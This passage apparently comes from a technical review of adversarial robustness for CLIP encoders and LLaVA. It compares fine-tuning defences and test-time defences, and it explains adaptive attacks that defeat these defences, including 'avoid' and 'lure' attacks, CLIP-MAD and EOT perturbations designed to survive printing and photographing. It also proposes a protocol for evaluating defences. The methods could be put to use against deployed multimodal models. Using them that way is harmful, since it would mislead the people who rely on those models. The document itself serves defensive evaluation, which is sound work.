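| TeCoA-2 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE-2 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE-4 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

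TeCoA is ahead on ImageNet because it was trained on ImageNet's labels, which also explains why TeCoA-2 beats the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images. On the other datasets, FARE-4 and TeCoA-2 are the most informative pair to compare because their clean accuracies are almost equal. FARE-4 is better in all three columns, with a lead of 5.4 points at 4/255.

FARE-4's half-point lead over TeCoA-4 at 4/255 means little, however, because it comes mostly from PCAM, one of the 13 datasets. The task in PCAM is to tell whether a tissue image shows a tumour. FARE-4 scores 50.0% on it without an attack and 50.2% at either budget, about what a model would score by giving the same answer for every image. An attack can hardly lower such a score. Without PCAM, the averages at 4/255 are 31.0% for FARE-4 and 30.9% for TeCoA-4. FARE does gain about 7 points of clean accuracy over TeCoA.

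Accuracy also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. At 4/255, FARE-4 has 74.4% accuracy on STL-10, which has ten everyday classes, but only 2.6% on types of aircraft. On EuroSAT's satellite images, its clean accuracy is 18.3%, against 62.6% for the original CLIP, so it would be a poor choice for a satellite application even without attacks.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues later applied FARE to larger encoders, again with a training budget of 2/255. Robust accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255 was 47.6% for ViT-L/14, 48.4% for ViT-H/14 and 41.8% for ViT-g/14. They suggest that ViT-g/14, the largest, did worse because it was trained with smaller batches. On this evidence, encoders larger than ViT-L/14 offer little extra robustness.

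### LEAF and the text encoder

The same paper applies FARE's idea to the text encoder. Its method, LEAF, trains the encoder so that changing one character in a sentence barely changes the sentence's vector. To find a harmful change quickly, LEAF puts a space at each of 50 random positions in turn and keeps the position where the space moves the vector furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there. It rejects changes that create a new English word, since "cat" and "car" ought to have different vectors. Without this rule, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 65.5%.

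The researchers tested all four combinations of ordinary and robust encoders for ViT-L/14. The model sorts news items from the AG-News dataset by topic, and the attacker may change one character.

| Robust encoders | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | AG-News, clean | AG-News, one character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image (FARE) | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
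| Text (LEAF) | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

A robust text encoder gives no protection against altered images. It helps when the attacker controls the text, for example a search query, but it lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by two or three points. Nobody in this study attacked the image and the text together, so the last row doesn't show how the model would perform against an attacker who can change both. A tester who swaps in LEAF also has to recompute every image perturbation, because LEAF changes the class vectors.

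### Semantic-aware fine-tuning

Other successors build on TeCoA's use of text. PMG-AFT adds terms that tie the fine-tuned encoder to the original CLIP, and TGA-ZSR adds text-guided attention. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, change the attack that generates the training images. They computed ordinary perturbations against "A photo of a {label}" for six animal classes. Every attacked image became less similar to that sentence, but only 64.8% became less similar to a language model's fuller descriptions of the animal.

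SAFT attacks the average similarity between an image and five text descriptions of its class, and trains the encoder to restore it. To remove false descriptions, it keeps the five whose text vectors are closest to the class name's. SAFT-L uses descriptions from a language model; for SAFT-M, that model also sees example pictures.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on Tiny ImageNet with a budget of 1/255 and tested it on 15 other datasets at the same budget. Under 100-step PGD, SAFT-L kept 35.4% accuracy, while TGA-ZSR, the best earlier method, kept 31.5%. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, SAFT-L kept 30.1% and TGA-ZSR 28.9%, reducing SAFT-L's lead by about two thirds. At 4/255, SAFT-L kept 8.7% on average and 2.1% on ImageNet.

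Some of these attacks need rechecking. PMG-AFT scored 15.0% on ImageNet under PGD but 19.2% under AutoAttack, which includes a stronger form of PGD and should give the lower score. Either the settings differed or AutoAttack missed perturbations that PGD found.

SAFT-L's results for ViT-L/14 also contain an apparent error. On three datasets, its accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy to two decimals. The printed average is 53.5%, but the printed entries average 55.7%, so the error probably arose in copying the table rather than in the experiment. On the other 12 datasets, SAFT-L averages 49.0% and FARE 37.9%, so SAFT-L's lead doesn't depend on the three doubtful entries. However, both encoders were fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, and the choice of fine-tuning dataset strongly affects the results.

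### The Tiny ImageNet baselines

Papers on test-time defences usually compare against TeCoA and FARE, but often use much weaker versions than the originals. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* fine-tuned its own versions on Tiny ImageNet, and *ATAC* uses the same baselines. The table lists these versions beside the models that Schlarmann and colleagues trained.

| | Schlarmann and colleagues | *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* |
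|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 |
| Fine-tuning data | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes |
| Test attack | two APGD attacks, 100 steps each | PGD, 10 steps |
| Test datasets | 13 | 16 |
| Undefended CLIP, clean | 73.1% | 61.5% |
| TeCoA-4, clean | 54.2% | 35.6% |
| TeCoA-4, attacked at 4/255 | 31.9% | 10.0% |
| FARE-4, clean | 61.1% | 46.2% |
| FARE-4, attacked at 4/255 | 32.4% | 3.7% |

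The models on the left kept three to nine times as much accuracy as those on the right, even though they faced the stronger attack. The test-time defence proposed in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* scores 20.6% at 4/255, which is twice TeCoA's score in the right-hand column but well below both scores in the left-hand one. The paper includes the fine-tuned models only as a reference and tests its defence on the smaller encoder, so these figures don't show which approach is better. Given the higher scores on the left, the right-hand column can't be cited as evidence that a test-time defence beats adversarial fine-tuning.

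To test how much of the difference comes from the data and how much from the encoder, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on both datasets and attacked every version with 100-step PGD at 1/255.

| Method | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.1% | 26.0% | 53.6% | 31.3% |
| FARE | 58.7% | 17.9% | 58.3% | 30.9% |
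| PMG-AFT | 37.4% | 27.5% | 55.0% | 32.8% |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.6% | 31.5% | 62.4% | 29.0% |
| SAFT-L | 55.3% | 35.4% | 63.1% | 30.8% |

The column headings give the fine-tuning data, and each figure is an average over 15 other datasets, 14 of which are the same in both halves of the table. On those 14, FARE's accuracy under attack rises from 18.4% with fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet to 32.0% with fine-tuning on ImageNet. The amount of training was similar, with ten passes through about 100,000 pictures for Tiny ImageNet and one pass through about 1.2 million for ImageNet, so the variety and quality of the pictures probably made the difference.

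The size of the encoder matters even more for FARE. When Zhang and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet but replaced ViT-B/32 with ViT-L/14, FARE's accuracy under attack rose from 17.9% to 43.5%. The right-hand column of the previous table therefore combines two disadvantages, either of which would have made FARE look weak.

SAFT-L's robustness lead also disappears with ImageNet training. All five methods then score between 29.0% and 32.8% under attack, although SAFT-L's clean accuracy is still 5 to 10 points above that of TeCoA, FARE and PMG-AFT. A ranking of fine-tuning methods on Tiny ImageNet shows which one works best with a small, narrow dataset. A ranking based on ImageNet or a larger dataset would be more useful for choosing an encoder, and a new defence should be compared with the published FARE and TeCoA weights on the same backbone.

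### Inside LLaVA

A robust image encoder should also make LLaVA harder to fool. To test this, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced only the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and tried to make the model output each of six chosen texts, such as advice to sell one's stocks, on 25 images per text. At both 2/255 and 4/255, the attack always succeeded with the original CLIP and never with TeCoA-4 or FARE-4. Each attack took 10,000 steps. Attacks of 500 steps were much less effective even against LLaVA with other encoders, so their failure would not have shown that TeCoA-4 and FARE-4 were robust.

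*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, June 2026) compared a wider range of encoders in LLaVA-1.5. One is Sim-CLIP, which, like FARE, keeps its vectors close to those of the original CLIP. Others come from AdvXL, which trained CLIP-style models on attacked images from the start, using web-scale image–text data. The table gives the average captioning score (CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people) on two datasets.

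| Encoder | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, starred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE-4 | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 85.6 | 49.4 | 30.3 | 11.2 |
| ViT-B/16, attacked ImageNet images only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| AdvXL, CLIP-style, size L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXL, CLIP-style, size H | 100.0 | 86.8 | 69.6 | 44.2 |

The unstarred columns come from one 100-step APGD run in 16-bit precision, aimed at a single reference caption. The starred column comes from a stronger attack with the same budget, which used several reference captions and then ran again in 32-bit precision on the images that had survived. The stronger attack cuts FARE-4's score by two thirds and the L-sized AdvXL model's by about one third.

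The unstarred figures at 4/255 are therefore probably far too high as well. On COCO, one of the two captioning datasets, Malik and colleagues report 67.2 for FARE-4 at that budget, while Schlarmann and colleagues report 40.9 with the longer attack. Malik and colleagues had retrained FARE-4 for larger input images, which may account for part of the difference.

In the starred column, the L-sized AdvXL encoder scores more than three times as high as FARE-4, although both are ViT-L/14 models. It also gets more questions about pictures right, 25.9% against 14.2%. Malik and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training on huge numbers of image–text pairs, and they argue that FARE and Sim-CLIP can't improve much further while they have to stay close to CLIP's original vectors. The explanation is plausible, but the encoders differ in more than one way. The AdvXL encoders had far more adversarial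 training, and LLaVA was trained around them, whereas FARE is meant to be added to a LLaVA that has already been trained.

Training LLaVA itself on attacked images did not make up for an encoder that was not already robust. With the original CLIP encoder, this training lowered the clean captioning score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strong attack still reduced the score to zero. With the L-sized AdvXL encoder, the same training raised the score under the strong attack from 41.6 to 43.5.

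### Photographs that nobody has perturbed

A model that resists tiny pixel changes may not handle unusual photographs any better. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) reports an audit of 22 models, including three of OpenAI's CLIP models, four FARE models and two TeCoA models. The test images included objects with misleading words stuck on them, difficult photographs from ImageNet-A, and generated pictures of animals in confusing scenes. Robust CLIP mostly did worse than plain CLIP. It scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the photographs with misleading words, both lower than the original models' scores.

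The audit compares families of models rather than matched pairs, which weakens the result somewhat. ImageNet-A scores depend strongly on the encoder. Wang and colleagues measured 31.4% for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and 49.4% for its ViT-B/16, so a different mix of encoders in each family could produce a gap without any fine-tuning. ImageNet-A also contains only photographs that a conventional network, ResNet-50, had misclassified.

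The same effect is milder in matched pairs. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, Schlarmann and colleagues measured 87.9% for the original ViT-L/14, 85.5% for FARE-2, 80.2% for FARE-4 and 74.3% for TeCoA-4. On sketches, FARE-2 did as well as the original, and TeCoA-4 lost 5 points. The loss seems larger for TeCoA and seems to grow with the training budget, much like the loss of ordinary clean accuracy.

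In their 2024 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern for plain CLIP. CLIP's ViT-B/32 scored 69.3% on ImageNet-R, against 44.7% for the same architecture trained on ImageNet labels, even though CLIP was worse on ImageNet. But CLIP did worse than the ImageNet-trained model on artificial corruptions and under attack. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of CLIP's advantage on natural images came from overlap between the test images and its training data. Together with the audit, these results are a good reason not to infer one kind of robustness from another. None of these tests of natural variation covers the rotation, colour shift and noise of a camera, so C_T for the fine-tuned encoders still has to be measured.

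### What is known about attacks that expect the camera

A literature search found no study that runs an EOT attack over rotation, colour and noise on several CLIP-type encoders under one protocol. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* tests the transformations without an attacker, while the fine-tuning papers evaluate only attacks that don't use them.

In the closest experiment, Malik and colleagues ran EOT with noise alone against LLaVA with the original CLIP, while the system added random noise to each incoming image. Accuracy under attack still rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The noise may offer real protection, or the attack may have been too weak, as plain EOT was in the Imagenette experiment described earlier. Malik and colleagues say the result doesn't extend to an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

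They also measured how noise changes LLaVA's internal image vectors. With the original CLIP, strong noise raised the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean versions from 0.53 to 0.71. With their most robust model, the similarity was about 0.95 before any noise was added, and noise hardly changed it. Photographing the attacked images will therefore probably undo an ordinary PGD attack on plain CLIP much more often than one on a fine-tuned encoder. If a tester computes the perturbations without accounting for the camera and then photographs the results, plain CLIP could even score higher than FARE, simply because noise disrupts the perturbations against it more easily.

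The published figures give only a rough estimate of R_T for a fine-tuned encoder. FARE-2 scores 74.2% on clean ImageNet pictures and 46.1% at 2/255. Suppose the camera alone lowers its accuracy by 8 points, so that C_T is 66.2%. Accuracy under the best attack can't be higher than that, because the attacker can choose to change nothing. If the damage from the attacker and the camera simply adds up, as it roughly did for conventional networks in the experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, R_T would be about 38%. At 4/255, where R is 16.6%, the same calculation gives about 9%, with the same upper limit. These ranges are too wide to rank encoders by, and only an EOT run on each encoder would narrow them.

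## Evaluating defences that transform the image at test time

Some defences rotate, recolour or add noise to each incoming image. These changes, which a camera also makes by accident, are meant to disrupt the adversarial perturbation while leaving the picture recognisable. Such defences need no training and work with any published encoder. Their reported scores at 4/255 reach 81% for encoders that score zero without them.

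Most of these scores come from perturbations computed on the undefended encoder. Let D be the defended system and r its random choices. The usual test runs PGD on CLIP without the defence, and then counts how often D classifies x + δ correctly. An attacker who knows the defence would instead compute

δ = argmax E_r [ L(D_r(x + δ), y) ].

A tester can attack these defences with expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging gradients over the defence's transformations instead of over changes in camera view. Without this step, the test shows only that ordinary PGD perturbations stop working when the image is rotated, which is also true for undefended CLIP. Croce and colleagues re-attacked nine test-time defences in 2022 and found that none was significantly more robust than existing models without such a defence.

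### How four of the defences work

TTC (test-time counterattack) comes from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* and uses the false stability described at the start. It adds random noise of up to 4/255 and measures how far the image vector moves. If the vector moves by at least 20% of its length, TTC treats the image as clean and classifies the noisy version. Otherwise, it runs a few PGD steps of its own to push the vector as far as possible from its starting point, then classifies the result.

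*R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead makes 64 randomly altered copies of the image. It adjusts the prompt by one optimiser step to increase CLIP's confidence on the copies where it is already most confident, then takes a weighted average of the predictions over all copies. Copies whose vectors lie close to those of other copies get more weight, so the attacked original gets almost none.

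ATAC subtracts the image vector v(x) from the vectors of five fixed views (a mirror image and rotations by ±15 and ±30 degrees) and averages the five resulting shifts to get d. If the shifts point in nearly the same direction (an average cosine similarity with d above 0.85), ATAC classifies the image as attacked and replaces its vector with v(x) + 7·d. Otherwise it leaves the vector unchanged.

MAC (multi-view guided adaptive counterattack), by Kim and Um, combines TTC's counterattack with random views. It computes a four-step counterattack for the original image and for one randomly altered copy. It then alters both images, measures how far each one's vector moves, and applies more of the counterattack when the vector moves further. Finally, MAC averages the class similarities of the two images.

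| Defence | Decides how to act by | Encoder and datasets | PGD steps | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | movement under noise | ViT-B/32, 16 | 10 | 20.6% |
| R-TPT | agreement between copies | ViT-B/16, 8 | 100 | 41.2% |
| ATAC | agreement between shifts | ViT-B/32, 13 | 10 | 80.9% |
| MAC | movement under a random change | ViT-B/32, 10 | 100 | 45.2% |

The figures in the last column aren't comparable across defences, because the datasets and attacks differ. The R-TPT average also includes an error. For the Aircraft dataset, the robust accuracy of every method equals its clean accuracy, even for undefended CLIP, which scores about zero on most of the other datasets. Kim and Um report the same R-TPT results for ViT-L/14 on the other seven datasets, but 17.2% on Aircraft instead of 31.7%. With their Aircraft result, the average falls from 51.4% to 49.6%.

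Most of R-TPT's protection comes from its simplest part, a plain average over the random copies of the image. With CLIP's ResNet-50 at 1/255, Sheng and colleagues measured an accuracy under attack of 2.4% without a defence, 3.6% with prompt tuning alone, 41.3% with the plain average and 45.8% with the full method. An attack that still works on the random copies would therefore probably defeat most of the defence, even if it ignored the prompt tuning and the weighting of the copies.

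### ATAC and the leaked label

ATAC classifies attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which should not happen. Averaged over 13 datasets, its accuracy is 60.2% on clean images and 80.9% on attacked ones. The gap is largest on Country211, where the task is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in. Accuracy there is 16.5% on clean images and 65.6% on attacked ones.

On Country211, ATAC misclassified 83.5% of unmodified photographs but only 34.4% of those attacked with PGD. The attack made ATAC more accurate, so an attacker would have done better by leaving the images unchanged, which is always an option.

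According to *ATAC*, untargeted PGD needs the true label to lower that class's score, and it moves the image vector directly away from the class, so the direction of movement reveals the label. The defence estimates this direction from the five views and reverses it.

The arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. If m is the average vector of the five views, then d = m − v(x), and the corrected vector is

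v(x) + 7·(m − v(x)) = 7·m − 6·v(x).

ATAC therefore gives the attacked image a weight of minus six. In an invented example, the attack has made a photograph of a dog look like a cat, and the views undo only part of the damage.

| | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Average of the five views | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 7 × views − 6 × attacked image | 1.10 | −0.05 |

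Averaging the views would still give "cat", but ATAC predicts "dog" by a wide margin because the attack lowered the score for "dog" so far. (Rescaling the corrected vector to length one doesn't change the order of the classes.) The same thing happens even if CLIP could not have recognised the clean photograph, because PGD lowers the score of whichever class is labelled correct and the correction raises it again.

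The printed formula for ATAC's shift presumably has the wrong sign, so anyone who re-implements the method should check it. The formula subtracts the views from the original, which in this example would strengthen "cat", but the stated aim is to recover the original meaning. That would require subtracting the original from the views.

To test the diagnosis, *ATAC* varies how much the attack depends on the true label. The table gives average accuracy over six datasets.

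| Attack | Undefended CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD, 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| Untargeted PGD, 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| PGD that stops at the first misclassification | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| Label-free, moves the image vector away | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| Targeted at a wrong class | 0.2% | 35.4% |

The results are consistent with ATAC working by reversing an attack's push away from the true class. ATAC does better when PGD has a larger budget and can push harder, and it has less to reverse when an attack pushes less or aims elsewhere. The label-free attack is the weakest of the five against plain CLIP but the second strongest against ATAC, so an attack's success against plain CLIP is a poor guide to its success against ATAC.

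Two of the checks described earlier would have caught the problem without knowing how ATAC works. At a budget of 127.5/255, accuracy should fall to chance, which is about 4% on these six datasets, but ATAC scored 88.7%. An untargeted attack should also do at least as well as a targeted one, but here it left more than twice as many images correctly classified as the targeted one did.

AutoAttack didn't reveal the problem. *ATAC* reports 59.3% under AutoAttack's extended version at 1/255, and 60.2% at 4/255. AutoAttack searches thoroughly for perturbations that fool the model it is given, but if that model is plain CLIP, the result is weak evidence of ATAC's robustness.

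### Attacking through ATAC and TTC

*ATAC* also reports two attacks that know the defence completely, which is more than most papers in this area do. Both replace ATAC's on-off decision with a smooth one. Let τ be the agreement between the shifts. Instead of applying the correction fully above 0.85 and not at all below, the attack multiplies it by

1 / (1 + exp(−40·(τ − 0.85))),

which is close to 0 or 1 except near the threshold and has a usable gradient.

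The "avoid" attack is designed to fool plain CLIP while keeping τ low, so that ATAC does not apply its correction. The "lure" attack raises τ so that the correction is applied, and computes the loss after the correction so that the corrected vector is wrong. Similar attacks on TTC give the second row of the table, which shows average accuracy over six datasets at 4/255.

| Defence | Plain PGD | Avoid | Lure |
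|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 76.7% | 24.3% | 7.2% |
| TTC | 16.5% | 2.8% | 1.3% |

Some of the printed averages are slightly off. ATAC's six individual results average 79.7%, 24.6% and 7.7%. With the corrected averages, ATAC still loses about nine tenths of its robustness once the attacker takes the defence into account.

*ATAC* describes what remains as nontrivial robustness, but I would not count on it surviving a stronger attack.

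ATAC's five views are fixed, so an attacker can compute exact gradients through every rotation, yet the attack used only ten steps from a single starting point. The scores are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests 240 images per dataset. The evaluation also didn't combine the two attacks by keeping the better one for each image. The paper counts the attacker's computing time as an advantage of ATAC, but the attack took only 0.65 seconds per image.

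The TTC row adds a result missing from the original paper. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* assumes an attacker who has CLIP's weights but doesn't know about the counterattack. It acknowledges that adaptive attacks have broken earlier test-time defences, and its appendix describes one against TTC that approximates the counterattack with a single gradient step, but it reports no scores for that attack. The version of TTC in the table uses a counterattack budget of 2/255 instead of the original 4/255.

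### MAC and a column that can't be compared

Kim and Um tested four defences with several attacks at 4/255. One of the attacks, DI²-FGSM, is PGD except that, at half of the steps on average, it randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient. The defence in the third row, MTA, combines the vectors of up to 127 random views.

| Defence | PGD | DI²-FGSM | Attack fitted to MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
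| MAC | 45.2% | 21.3% | 17.5% |
| R-TPT | 37.5% | 20.8% | 36.2% |
| MTA | 25.8% | 14.5% | 29.8% |
| TTC | 6.8% | 5.1% | 2.4% |

The attack in the last column ran every image through MAC and maximised the loss of MAC's answer. The other three defences were therefore tested against perturbations computed on a different system, and MTA even scores higher against these than against plain PGD. R-TPT's score is twice MAC's in this column, but that doesn't show it is twice as robust against an informed attacker. A fair comparison would use a separate attack for each defence, computed through that defence with equal effort. R-TPT's score under such an attack is unknown, since Sheng and colleagues report no attack on the defended system.

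MAC's own 17.5% is only an upper limit, and there are reasons to think it is too high. The attack runs the complete defence forwards, but computes gradients as if the defence had left the image unchanged. MAC rotates its altered copy by up to 5 degrees and shifts it by up to 4%, which can move a detail near a corner by more than 20 pixels. The gradient for that detail is then applied to the wrong part of the original. In the experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues described earlier, attacks using exact gradients were much stronger than those using this shortcut.

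The shortcut isn't needed for MAC's random changes, which all have exact gradients. Only the counterattack is awkward to differentiate, because it consists of gradient steps and so requires second derivatives. A tester can approximate it with one step, as suggested in the appendix on TTC, or recompute it at each attack step and treat it as a constant.

The attack also drew only one altered copy per step, used a step size of 1/255 and started from only one point. As in the earlier calculation for noisy gradients, more draws or smaller steps might lower the 17.5% figure even without better gradients.

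MAC's protection comes mostly from its geometric changes. Without them, its accuracy under plain PGD falls from 45.2% to 6.0%. ATAC also depends on geometric changes. Its accuracy on five datasets fell from 76.6% to 2.7% when colour changes replaced the flip and rotations. Both defences rely on adversarial perturbations failing when the image moves by a few pixels, and EOT is designed to produce perturbations that still work after such shifts.

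### One weak point in six defences

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) re-examined six recent test-time defences for CLIP and found that their reported robustness was substantially overestimated. The defences failed under basic adaptive attacks.

The paper attributes the failures to a shared assumption that some measurement differs between clean and attacked images. Each defence uses such a measurement to decide whether to keep CLIP's answer or change it. The difference holds for ordinary attacks because they aren't designed to remove it. The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD, manipulates the measurement so that attacked images no longer produce the values the defence relies on. It doesn't need full gradients through the defence, and testers can add it to existing attacks. Across 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of several kinds of defence.

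In general form, an attack of this type maximises

L(x + δ, y) − λ·q(x + δ),

where q is the measurement, with its sign chosen so that high values mean "attacked", and λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. ATAC's "avoid" attack has this form.

TTC's accuracy depends heavily on one measurement, which is how strongly an image's vector reacts to noise. With its threshold of 0.2, TTC reaches 39.2% accuracy at an attack budget of 1/255, averaged over 16 datasets. With a threshold of 0.05, it mistakes most attacked images for clean ones, and accuracy falls to 4.6%. An attacker can get the same result without changing the threshold, by making the attacked image's vector react to noise as strongly as a clean image's does.

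Against both ATAC and TTC, attacks that triggered the defence and made it go wrong worked better than attacks that avoided triggering it. The tester should therefore try both kinds.

### Does the attacker have to know the defence?

Sheng and colleagues justify computing their attacks on plain CLIP by arguing that real attackers work with open-source models and don't know which algorithm the victim runs. This is a reasonable description of some attackers, since the encoder is public but a company's choice of defence may not be.

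The published results allow a test of this reply because they include attacks that use no knowledge of the defence. One is DI²-FGSM, which takes no more steps than PGD and whose random resizing is only a crude form of EOT. It still lowers MAC's accuracy from 45.2% to 21.3% and R-TPT's from 37.5% to 20.8%. Targeted PGD on plain CLIP lowers ATAC's accuracy from 81.4% to 35.4%, also without using knowledge of the defence.

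An attacker's ignorance of the defence gives the defender some protection. MAC and ATAC both do better against these attacks than against attackers who know which defence is in use, and the attack fitted to MAC hardly affected R-TPT. But the scores in the papers' main tables rest on a stronger assumption, that the attacker doesn't expect the image to be changed at all. An attacker who plans to print a picture and have it photographed already expects it to be rotated and blurred, and will prepare for that whether or not there is a defence.

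Secrecy is also hard to rely on, because the code for TTC, R-TPT and MAC is public and an attacker who suspects that one of them is in use can prepare for all three. Keeping the prompt text private doesn't help much either. Sheng and colleagues computed attacks with six different prompt templates, including "a toy" and "a origami", and undefended CLIP was vulnerable to all of these attacks.

A score against an attacker who does not know about the defence can still be worth reporting, provided the paper states this limitation. The attacker should lack only knowledge of the defence, and should be free to use random transformations, targets and early stopping.

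### The defences of 2026

Several newer defences use ideas similar to those above. For each one, the attack settings matter more than the reported score. The score measures robustness only if the attack targeted the complete defence. If the perturbations were computed on plain CLIP, it measures how poorly they transfer to the defended system. Each defence's description also suggests which attack a tester should try.

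*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, presented at ICLR 2026, builds on the observation that attacked images shift in one dominant direction when transformed, which it calls the defence direction, while clean images shift in scattered directions. This is very close to ATAC's idea, and the title suggests that the defence may rely on label leakage. The obvious tests are targeted, label-free and early-stopped attacks, along with an attack that makes the shifts scatter.

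Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* that the vectors of attacked images become inconsistent as fine detail is gradually removed. Ordinary PGD seems to put much of its perturbation in fine detail, judging by how easily blur and resampling disrupt it. EOT over blur and rescaling favours smooth patterns, which might not show this inconsistency at all.

*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) measures how an image responds and uses this to decide whether to correct it and how strongly. It calibrates the rule once and keeps it fixed for all datasets and budgets. It reports stable performance over the full range of attack budgets, while other defences degrade sharply. This stability may be a real strength, but ATAC's accuracy didn't fall with the budget either. Raising the budget to 128/255 and checking whether accuracy falls to chance would settle the question.

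*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports 60.7% accuracy for its defence on attacked ImageNet images, against 60.0% for R-TPT and 35.8% for TTC. On CIFAR-10, R-TPT does better than the new defence, with 82.1% against 53.7%. The attack was probably mild, because undefended CLIP kept 12.5% accuracy on STL-10, close to the 11.0% that the TTC paper reports at 1/255 and far from the 0.2% it reports at 4/255. These scores shouldn't go into a table beside results at 4/255.

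*TTP*, from CVPR 2026, uses padding to detect attacked images and adapts only to those. Like the six defences in the ICML paper, it depends on telling clean and attacked images apart, so evaluating it requires attacking the detector as well as the final answer.

### A minimum test

The EOT procedure given earlier needs only one change to attack such a defence. Where it passes the transformed image to the encoder, it should pass it to the complete defended system. With a camera in front, the objective becomes

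δ = argmax E_{t∼T, r} [ L(D_r(t(x + δ)), y) ].

The computation is manageable even for R-TPT. With 64 copies per image, 100 attack steps need about 6,400 forward and backward passes, roughly as many as the EOT run estimated earlier. Choosing the most confident copies is not differentiable, but the tester can make the choice again at each step and treat it as fixed when computing the gradient.

A score for a defence of this kind should come with at least the following runs, all on the same images.

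1. Clean images, with and without the defence, and with and without the camera transformations. A threshold set on ordinary photographs may mistake a tilted or noisy one for an attack, so the tester should also report how often the defence intervenes on clean images.
2. Attacks on the undefended encoder: untargeted, targeted and label-free PGD, PGD with early stopping, and EOT over a generic set of rotations, shifts and blurs. For each image, the strongest of these counts. The result is the score against an attacker who doesn't know the defence.
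3. An attack through the complete defence, with exact gradients wherever they exist, a smooth version of every threshold, and new random draws at each step. If the defence averages several views, the loss should use the averaged output.
4. Two further versions of that attack, one that keeps the defence from intervening and one that provokes it. Again the strongest perturbation counts for each image.
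5. The same attack with the defence's random numbers fixed and known. A large difference from run 3 means that the score depends on randomness, and that more draws per step may lower it.
6. A series of increasing budgets up to 128/255. Accuracy should fall to chance, and at no budget should it exceed clean accuracy.
7. The encoder without the defence, attacked with the same effort. For plain CLIP this is zero, but the comparison matters when the defence sits on top of a fine-tuned encoder.

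The last run can show that a defence does harm. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* adds TTC to its own version of FARE and reports that accuracy rises from 20.0% to 33.9% at 1/255. The attacker knew everything about the system in the first case, when it was just the encoder, but didn't know about TTC in the second. If an attack through both the encoder and TTC brought accuracy below 20.0%, the user would be better off without TTC.

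## Checking the simulation with printed and photographed images

Robust accuracy under T is only useful if T resembles the variation in real photographs, which can be checked by photographing physical objects. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to compute colour patterns for a turtle and a baseball, 3D-printed both, and took 100 photographs of each from many sides. The classifier gave the turtle its target label, "rifle", in 82% of the photographs and some other wrong label in 16%. It gave the baseball its target label in 59%, as mentioned earlier. The classifier recognised unattacked prints of both objects every time, so printing and photographing alone did not cause the errors.

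In simulation, 200 such patterns produced their target labels in 83.4% of views on average. Printing may not explain the baseball's lower score of 59%, because success varied between the 200 patterns with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, and 59% would be unremarkable even in simulation. The printed patterns also had to work under a wider T, which included camera noise and colour errors that the simulated test left out. To isolate the effect of printing, a tester needs simulated and photographed scores for the same object under the same conditions.

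### What a real capture adds

Printers can't reproduce every colour that a file can store. Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors in their 3D prints, and the errors varied from print to print. Ordinary printers also build most shades from tiny dots of a few inks, so a change of 4/255 becomes a slight change in the density of dots. The lens and sensor then have to blend the dots back into a shade.

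Light falls unevenly on a print, and glossy paper or a screen adds reflections. A reflection lowers the contrast of both the picture and the perturbation, and if it is bright enough to saturate the sensor, both disappear.

Perspective makes the near edge of a tilted picture look larger than the far edge. If a camera half a metre away photographs a 20 cm print at an angle of 45 degrees, the near edge appears about 1.33 times as tall as the far one. Rotation, shift and scale can't produce this, because they keep parallel lines parallel.

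The lens blurs some parts of the frame more than others. The phone then removes noise, sharpens edges, brightens shadows and compresses the file. The effects of these steps depend on the picture. A noise filter may erase a faint pattern in a clear sky but keep the same pattern in grass. Sharpening can strengthen a perturbation. Adding the same blur and noise to every image doesn't reproduce these changes.

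### Modelling the print and the camera

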